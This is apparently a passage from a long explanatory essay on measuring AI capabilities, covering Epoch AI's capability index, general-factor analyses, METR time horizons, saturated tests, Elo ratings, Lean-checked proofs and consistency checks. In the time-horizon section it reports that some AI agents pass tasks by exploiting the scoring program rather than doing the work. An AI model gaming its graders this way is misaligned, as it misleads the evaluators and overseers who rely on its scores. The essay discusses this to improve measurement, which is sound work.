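Since slopes are positive, the formula also gives the model with the higher *C* a higher predicted score on every benchmark, so the trade-offs between systems X and Y in the first section could not occur. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, and say they chose this form for its simplicity. It still predicts well, explaining 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The exceptions show some specialisation, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding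 test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

### How closely the tests agree

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. If scores are normally distributed, two benchmarks with this correlation put two randomly chosen models in the same order roughly 77% of the time. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

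A principal component analysis supports the same conclusion. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation in the ECI's data, and the benchmarks that contribute most to that component all have positive weights of similar size. The analysis filled in each model's missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

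*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyses 29 models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that covers many academic subjects. One factor dominated, and the subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main components. In simulations with the same number of models, the method detected clearly separate subject abilities, so its failure to find them in the real data is evidence against them. The method could still have missed small differences between subjects. The questions also share a format and an academic style, so agreement between them is less surprising than agreement between a physics exam and a computer game would be.

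The main reason for caution about all these correlations is that newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Any two benchmarks that include models from 2019 and 2025 will therefore rank them similarly, even if the skills they test are unrelated. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated in the same way, because both increase with age.

Krakauer checked for this by estimating each model's expected score from its release date and analysing only the differences from that estimate. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Shared progress over time had inflated the general factor, but most of the factor remained. A model that scored unusually well for its release date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

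### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, each improved by separate work. These abilities still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

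AI systems have differed in how broad their abilities are. AlphaGo could only play Go, while early language models, trained just to predict text, outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look almost the same in the two worlds, so Epoch AI looked at the variation that the general factor leaves unexplained. The second component gives positive weights to tests of computer use and other long tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on this component, which the essay calls "Claudiness", are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

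Anthropic concentrated on coding and other agentic work, and its models were less exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one deep ability governed everything, this focus should have helped with mathematics too. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as only weak evidence for the contingent world, because the component is barely larger than those that appear in random data of the same shape. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be better evidence, though that data could also improve other abilities.

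Which of these explanations is correct matters more for judging risk than the exact size of the general factor. In a deep world, a model's overall score would be a good guide to untested abilities, including dangerous ones, but in a contingent world it would be a poor guide to any ability outside the developers' usual targets. Progress would also be more expensive in a contingent world, because developers would have to pay for each improvement separately.

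Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which developers have not trained for, and checking whether it correlates with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar when they adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine mental functions and gave them to ten models. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on 11 ordinary benchmarks, as one would expect if a general ability underlies performance on different tasks. But scores on one of the tests, a set of visual puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With at most ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result suggests, but does not establish, that the puzzles measure a separate ability.

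Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general ECI. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a general ECI of 155 might have a mathematics ECI of 160, meaning that it does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Together, the domain scores form a small capability profile on a common scale. Each score requires at least two benchmarks in its domain, and the profile can include only domains that somebody has thought to test.

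### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest around 2023 and has weakened since. He divided models into four periods and analysed their scores on the same four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
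| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He argues that all abilities improved together at first because companies were all building larger models and training them on more data. Companies later took different approaches, with some models learning to reason at length before answering and others specialising in code or relying on tools.

The fall from 92% to 64% is large, but the 64% figure comes from only four models. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. A second component passes the usual threshold only in the first and last periods, which have the fewest models. Krakauer accepts that the last period has too few models for a statistical test.

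The better evidence is a fall from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods on a set of five benchmarks, with seven models in each period. Even there, a comparison with randomly shuffled scores supports one factor rather than two. Saturation may also have contributed to the fall. When most models score near the maximum on a test, their scores differ little and chance errors make up more of the difference, which weakens correlations.

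Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of all 19 models on the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he infers that getting better at one kind of task makes a model worse at another. But removing the first component would by itself produce an average close to this. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. If those scores vary equally on every benchmark, their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, as did school arithmetic with coding.

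Other methods find more dimensions. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted statistical models with one to twelve underlying skills to benchmark scores and selected the model with four. These skills improved at different rates as developers scaled up their language models. Finding four skills is compatible with a large general factor, because skills can be strongly correlated but distinct, like height and weight in people.

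### Adding people to the comparison

A general factor among AI models does not show whether they resemble people, and models with a perfect general factor can still be very jagged. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 100 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in clock reading, while people score 70 in mathematics and 90 in clock reading. One dimension describes the models perfectly, since every 20 extra points in mathematics come with 10 extra points in clock reading. People do not fit on that dimension, because their mathematics score is between those of the first two models but their clock-reading score is far above all three.

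Real tests produce the same conflict. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single value of *C* can place people both above and below the same model.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab addressed this in September 2026 with a version of the ECI that has four axes instead of one. It treats nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. In outline, the expected score on a benchmark is

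score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).

Here each θ is the test-taker's ability on one axis, each *a* is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *c* is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. The statistical fit determines the axes, and the researchers name each one after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

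| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science questions, research-level mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
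| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, since they have not taken the main tests |

This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. It is also more useful for judging whether AI has surpassed people, since the answer differs by axis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out days later and did very well on the newest ARC-AGI games, may already have changed the first row.

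The high position on the science axis is weaker evidence of skill at doing science than the axis's name suggests. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and experts scored 43%, largely because the questions cover the whole field and so favour anyone who remembers all of it. A working chemist needs to know one part of the field well and to design experiments, and the questions hardly test either.

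The axes are also less certain than they appear in the table. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis initially produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that new models in a series usually improve on their predecessors. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they make the results depend partly on what the researchers already believed.

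Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on the agentic axis, but fit the scores equally well. In those four runs, the leading models are still below average people on fluid intelligence but will soon overtake every human group on agentic tasks. We can't determine from the scores alone which placement is right. Better measurements of people would help most, especially on long tasks, where the human baselines come from a handful of results.

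### When a strength makes up for a weakness

The four-axis formula adds abilities together, so strengths can offset weaknesses, as in one version of Prunty and colleagues' formula. Specialists call such a model compensatory. A non-compensatory model instead multiplies together a separate probability for each ability.

Suppose a task draws on two skills, and a system's ability is 3 above what the task demands on one and 2 below on the other. If the skills have equal weights and a strength can offset a weakness, they combine to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5, and the expected score is σ(0.5) = 0.62. If the task instead requires both skills, the expected score is σ(3) × σ(−2) = 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.11.

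| Skills | A strength offsets a weakness | Both skills are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 10 and −2 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

Under compensatory scoring, the jagged system in the first row and the even one in the second score the same. When both skills are necessary, the even system is more than three times as likely to succeed, because the jagged system's weak skill is a bottleneck, as in the O-ring example. Raising that skill from −2 to 0 more than quadruples the jagged system's chance of success, while raising its strong skill from 3 to 10 barely changes it.

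Many tasks lie between these extremes. A model with a poor memory for facts can sometimes work out an answer by reasoning, but skill at algebra will not help a model that cannot read a chart if the numbers appear only in the chart.

The Policy Lab also tried a non-compensatory version, which never settled on a stable answer, and a mixed version, which did so only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well. These results justify using the compensatory version to predict benchmark averages with the available data. But they are weak evidence that strengths offset weaknesses in a long project, because the alternatives may need more data than a table that is 94% empty can provide. An index built by adding abilities may therefore overrate jagged systems for work in which every step has to succeed.

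### Order without distances

If one number does rank models well, we might also want it to measure how far apart they are, for instance to tell whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), argues that the index can order models but not determine the size of the gaps between them.

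He compares it to IQ. A classical IQ test ranks people by their total scores and then assigns numbers so that the results form a bell curve. The gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 because the test's designers chose that curve. Nobody has found that the two gaps represent the same difference in intelligence.

In the ECI, the logistic curve plays the same role. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The logistic curve places each model one unit above the last. A straight line would make the first gap about one and a half times the second, because the scores rise by 23 points and then by 15. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve.

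Lewis argues that comparing the same models on many benchmarks, easy and hard, establishes more than their order only if the curve relating capability to score has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and slope. He sees no good reason to expect that. If the shapes can vary, we can stretch any part of the capability scale and bend the curves to match without changing any predicted score, so only the order of the models is certain.

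He considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in practice, since the broad picture changes little. It changes little even if we discard the distances between models and keep only their ranks. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with those ranks, so a chart of ranks over time looks much like a chart of the ECI. Yet ranks are a bad measure of progress. If Anthropic released a far better model in one step, the top rank would rise by one, but if it released the same model as the last of 100 small improvements, the top rank would rise by 100.

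Lewis's more serious worry is that benchmarks change along with the models, because designers want tests that separate the current leaders. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Reasoning models arrived later that year, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which those models excel. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as high on average as earlier ones. The apparent acceleration could therefore come partly from newer benchmarks that favour reasoning models.

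He calls this explanation far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would fit the same data. But Ho and colleagues' own simulations also give reason for caution, because their method reported an acceleration an average of 38% of the time in artificial histories that had none. Their index also rates the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as possibly twice the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many people had the opposite impression. There is no independent measure of capability to show who is right.

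We can still rank models despite these problems. If one model scores higher than another across many relevant tests, it is probably better, and the better the tests, the more confident we can be. We can also compare some of the distances between models. Lewis notes that we can be sure the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, even without a unit of democracy. Similarly, we can often tell a large jump between models from a small one, but not whether the larger jump is 1.5 or 2 times the size of the smaller.

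Calculations in which the unit cancels out are also safe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress can sustain itself by multiplying the ECI points gained from better algorithms by the research productivity gained per ECI point. Stretching the scale would raise the first and lower the second by the same factor, provided that both describe the same range of models. Their average productivity gain of 9% per point over 16 points is a less reliable guide to the gain from the next point, because points may not be equally large throughout the scale.

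For most practical purposes, Lewis recommends asking narrower questions than how capable AI is. To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, he would look at incidents, insurance premiums, newly reported software flaws and the results of hacking tests. Each is an imperfect guide, but premiums have the advantage of being measured in money.

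## How to measure ability above the human range

Even in a single field such as mathematics, the ability of AI systems becomes harder to measure once they outperform the best people. The test may be too easy, so that every strong system gets nearly full marks. No person has scored in the upper part of the scale, so it is unclear what level of ability a score there represents. Human graders may also be unable to tell whether an answer is right.

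### When a test runs out of difficulty

A test is saturated when the best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates strong systems. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems, reached that point in little more than a year. At its launch in July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the problems, or 6.25% (three out of 48) according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a forecasting question that opened on the same day. Epoch AI later reported scores of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Later that month GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in a run by Epoch AI, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results.

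The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Errors matter most near the top of the scale. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%, and a model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers. Graders can also be faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January a fault in the grader for one problem had denied several models credit for a correct answer.

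OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions. The access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

A saturated test gives only a lower bound on ability. Two of the 43 problems are public, so Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. A model with a true success rate of 93% would solve all 41 about one time in twenty. Near the maximum score, large gains in ability also produce only small gains in score. Under the logistic formula behind the ECI, with a slope of 1, the improvement that lifts a model from 50% to 96% would lift a model at 97.6% only to 99.9%.

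### METR's time horizon

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, but somebody has to establish how hard they are. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and has three steps:

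1. Professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times, with a program scoring the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.

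The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)ᵇ),

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *H* is 8 hours and *b* is 1. The system then succeeds at a third of 16-hour tasks and at 80% of 2-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours. Its 99% horizon is only about 5 minutes. METR does not report horizons that high, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

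A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. It also averages over uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

To estimate *H*, METR needs some tasks that the system usually fails. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks lasting 8 hours or more, but these were soon too few. METR estimated *H* at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours", and it warns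 that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks.

Beyond the longest tasks, the estimated horizon depends on the assumed curve. Suppose a system succeeds at two thirds of 16-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Its horizon is 32 hours if *b* is 1 and 64 hours if *b* is 0.5. Choices in the analysis therefore matter more as the suite saturates. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier ones changed less.

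Cheating can matter even more. Some AI agents get a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. In June 2026 METR published time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated such runs. Suppose that in ten attempts at tasks of one length, an agent succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those runs are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is then shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure, and longer under the other two rules.

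Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

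Critics also question the human times. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human sample is very small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR partly agrees, saying that its testers know little about the project beforehand, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's, and that its tasks are cleaner than most real work.

Even with better sampling, a time horizon can show how much human-level work a system can do in a single task, but not whether it can do something beyond every human, because a task that no person can do has no human completion time.

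### How horizons differ between kinds of work

METR's main time-horizon figures mostly concern software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the other domains it has examined, METR found similar exponential growth but different absolute levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Even within AI research, agents' success rates vary widely between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of its research tasks estimated to take two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

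We can roughly estimate the horizons by drawing METR's curve through the first two figures, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. This gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and reports about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long.

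His comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon should not be read as the length of job one can hand over at work, but weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. An experienced researcher may finish in an hour what takes a newcomer several, so an hour in OpenAI's data contains more work than an hour in METR's. OpenAI also counts a task as a success only if the agent needs no human help, and real requests often leave out information that a benchmark would supply.

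METR has since changed its tests to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential improvement continued on some abilities, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

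### Contests between systems

A contest needs no human reference, because the opponent supplies the difficulty and the rules decide who won. Chess players and chess engines are both ranked by Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between two ratings. Player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91. After the game, A's rating changes by *K* × (actual score − expected score), where *K* sets the size of the adjustments. If *K* is 20 and A loses despite a 400-point lead, A drops about 18 points.

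The scale has no maximum. If A is 400 points above B and B is 400 above C, A's expected score against C is 0.99, even if A and C have never played each other. Engines' ratings can therefore keep rising as they play one another, and the best engines are now hundreds of points stronger than any person. But frequent draws can cause saturation again. If A wins 8 games out of 100, loses 2 and draws 90, it scores 53%, which corresponds to a lead of only 21 points even though A wins four times as often as it loses.

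A rating also hides particular weaknesses. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all three can have the same rating. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, note that particular superhuman Go programs have lost to simple strategies designed against them. Outside games, few activities have rules that decide the winner. If human voters decide instead, as in Arena, the rating measures what people prefer, which may differ from what is correct.

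Trying to beat a record that can always be improved is a similar contest. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR let six AI models continue from a recent record, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates that people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1%, mostly on ideas that fail. It defines an AI's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the AI and people achieve equal gains, and its estimates for the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain, but the test will remain hard enough to be useful as long as someone can still make training faster.

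### Open problems and machine-checked proofs

Unsolved problems directly test whether a system can go beyond what people have achieved, and they have no published solution for a model to memorise. But the successes that companies announce are hard to interpret, because outsiders often do not know how many problems the model attempted, what the attempts cost or how much people helped.

Adamczewski and Bloom fixed these conditions in advance in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom runs a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. He selected 68 open conjectures, judging that a person who resolved any one of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models attempted each conjecture once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

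A gap of two successes to none could easily be luck. Repeated runs are better evidence that Astra's ability is real, since it resolved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets it resolved three more, including a problem Erdős had posed in 1931, for a total of five. These extra attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test, and the total of five should not be read as a benchmark score. The test is too hard to rank the four models that scored zero, which is the opposite problem to saturation. A failure is also little help in judging how far a problem is beyond a system's reach, because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until somebody solves it.

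Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean, a proof assistant, to grade answers that nobody had seen before. Mathematicians or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program checks every step. The model had to prove either the conjecture or its negation. A separate checker confirmed that the model had proved exactly the stated conjecture, without adding assumptions or tampering with the definitions. The grader therefore doesn't need to be able to find the proof, or even follow it.

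The alternative is to have experts read the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, in which 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems. Referees can judge novelty and clarity as well as correctness, but they may disagree, and someone has to repeat the work for every new system.

Machine checking scales much better than human reading. The commentator thezvi reported in *AI #196* in November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one commentator's account, but at ten seconds a line, a person working full time would need over twenty years to read a proof as long as the original.

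A checked proof shows only that the formal statement is true. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended and decide whether the result matters. Many results are also laborious to formalise, so a model may find a correct argument and get no credit. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many but not all have Lean proofs, and the company says the others could contain errors. Only the formalised ones are firm evidence until experts have read the rest. A list of successes also does not give a success rate without the number of failed attempts.

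### Consistency checks

We can sometimes show that a superhuman system is wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament but only a 40% chance of reaching the final. The team cannot win without reaching the final, so at least one forecast must be off by 5 percentage points or more.

Fluri and colleagues put this in general form. They choose a relation *P* between inputs and a relation *Q* that the correct answers must satisfy whenever *P* holds. A system *f* is consistent if

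P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

for all inputs. A single violation proves an error, though not which answer is wrong.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that evaluates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Each of the four checks compares two positions that should have practically the same value.

| Change to the position | Positions | Evaluation moved by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
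|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that cut its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that deliberately searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

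These checks reveal flaws that Elo ratings miss, but they cannot show that a system is good. An engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all four. The checks also work only where people know some rule that correct answers must satisfy. Chess symmetries are easy to state, but there is no comparable rule for whether a company should enter a new market.

### Real-world outcomes

Outcomes provide evidence even when nobody can grade individual decisions. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests AI is finding flaws on a large scale. But the count also depends on how many people were looking and how quickly they published, and it doesn't measure any one model's ability.

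METR tried to measure AI's effect on research by investigating Anthropic for 11 weeks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right, because by Amdahl's law, speeding up a little over half the work twelvefold would make the work as a whole 1.9 times as fast.

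METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's claim because Anthropic had parts of the report redacted.

### Abilities without a reliable check

Mathematics, programming and games have checks that still work when a system is better than its examiners, but judgment, strategy and taste mostly lack them. METR's new suite includes some tasks that test these less checkable abilities. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's agents have similar weaknesses in research judgment and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half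 of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Researchers can measure these gaps because people still outperform AI systems in these areas. METR's researchers can recognise a useless evaluation, but they might not recognise a valuable one if its value depended on an idea they did not understand. Mathematics has a similar gap, since FrontierMath Erdős tests whether a system can answer questions but not whether it can find questions worth asking.

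Waiting for outcomes helps only when there are enough of them. To distinguish a strategist who succeeds 55% of the time from one who succeeds the usual 50%, we would need about 400 comparable decisions. A chess engine can play that many games quickly, but a government may face a given kind of crisis only once in a generation.

Limits on what graders can recognise skew a measured capability profile. Suppose a system is five standard deviations above the human average in both mathematics and strategy, but graders can recognise good strategy only up to two standard deviations above that average. The system would score 5 in mathematics and 2 in strategy, so its abilities would look uneven even though they were equal. Real systems probably are better at mathematics than at strategy, because developers can most easily train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But if strategy scores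 stopped rising, we could not tell from the scores alone whether the systems had stopped improving or the graders had reached their limit.

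## What tests miss when abilities are many and separate

Graders may fail to recognise brilliant strategy even when they know to test for it. An AI system may also have strengths in areas nobody has tested. Tests of one skill at a time may miss what it can do by combining skills or with better software around it. Reassuring scores on every tested ability therefore don't establish an upper limit on what the system can do.

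### Areas nobody has tested

Small risks add up quickly when abilities are separate. As an invented example, suppose evaluators have left 40 areas untested, and each has a 5% chance of containing a dangerous strength. If the areas are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. To get that chance below 10%, the evaluators would have to test and clear 38 of the 40 areas.

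The general factor among AI models suggests that real abilities are correlated. To allow for this, we can write a system's ability in area *i* as

aᵢ = √ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ,

where *m* is a general ability that affects every area, *eᵢ* is specific to one area, and ρ is the correlation between any two areas. Both *m* and *eᵢ* follow a standard normal distribution. An ability counts as dangerous if it is in the top 5%, which means above 1.645.

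| Correlation between areas | Chance of at least one dangerous strength | Average number of strengths if there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 23% | 8.7 |
| 1 | 5% | 40 |

The expected number of dangerous strengths is two in every row, since 40 × 0.05 = 2. When abilities are more correlated, those strengths are concentrated in fewer systems, so surprises are rarer but larger.

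Correlation between abilities also makes tests in one area informative about the others. If ρ is 0.5, a system with average general ability has a 33% chance of having at least one undetected dangerous strength, while a system one standard deviation above average has a 98% chance. A high correlation should therefore reassure evaluators about mediocre systems, but not about the leading ones, which worry them most.

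Nobody knows how strongly untested areas correlate. If their correlation matched the median between existing benchmarks, 0.73, the chance would be between 23% and 44%. But developers train their models for the skills that benchmarks measure, and other abilities may not improve with them. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. If the 40 areas fell into three independent groups, with perfect correlation inside each group, the chance would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. However, these models are long out of date, and an untested area might belong to none of the groups.

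### Skills in combination

Ten axes form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and 40 areas form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Researchers study some pairs far more than others. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) counted 1,864 papers that examined reasoning together with the literal meaning of language, but only 40 that examined cultural competence together with the use of language in context, although persuading people abroad requires both.

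Scores on single skills can fail to predict how well a model combines them, so combinations need testing too. In a controlled experiment reported in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers taught small language models simple operations one at a time, such as moving the first digit of a number to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. The first operation turns 26647378 into 66473782, and the second turns that into 66747328. When a model had to apply two operations in one go, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When it wrote down the intermediate result and then applied the second operation separately, accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

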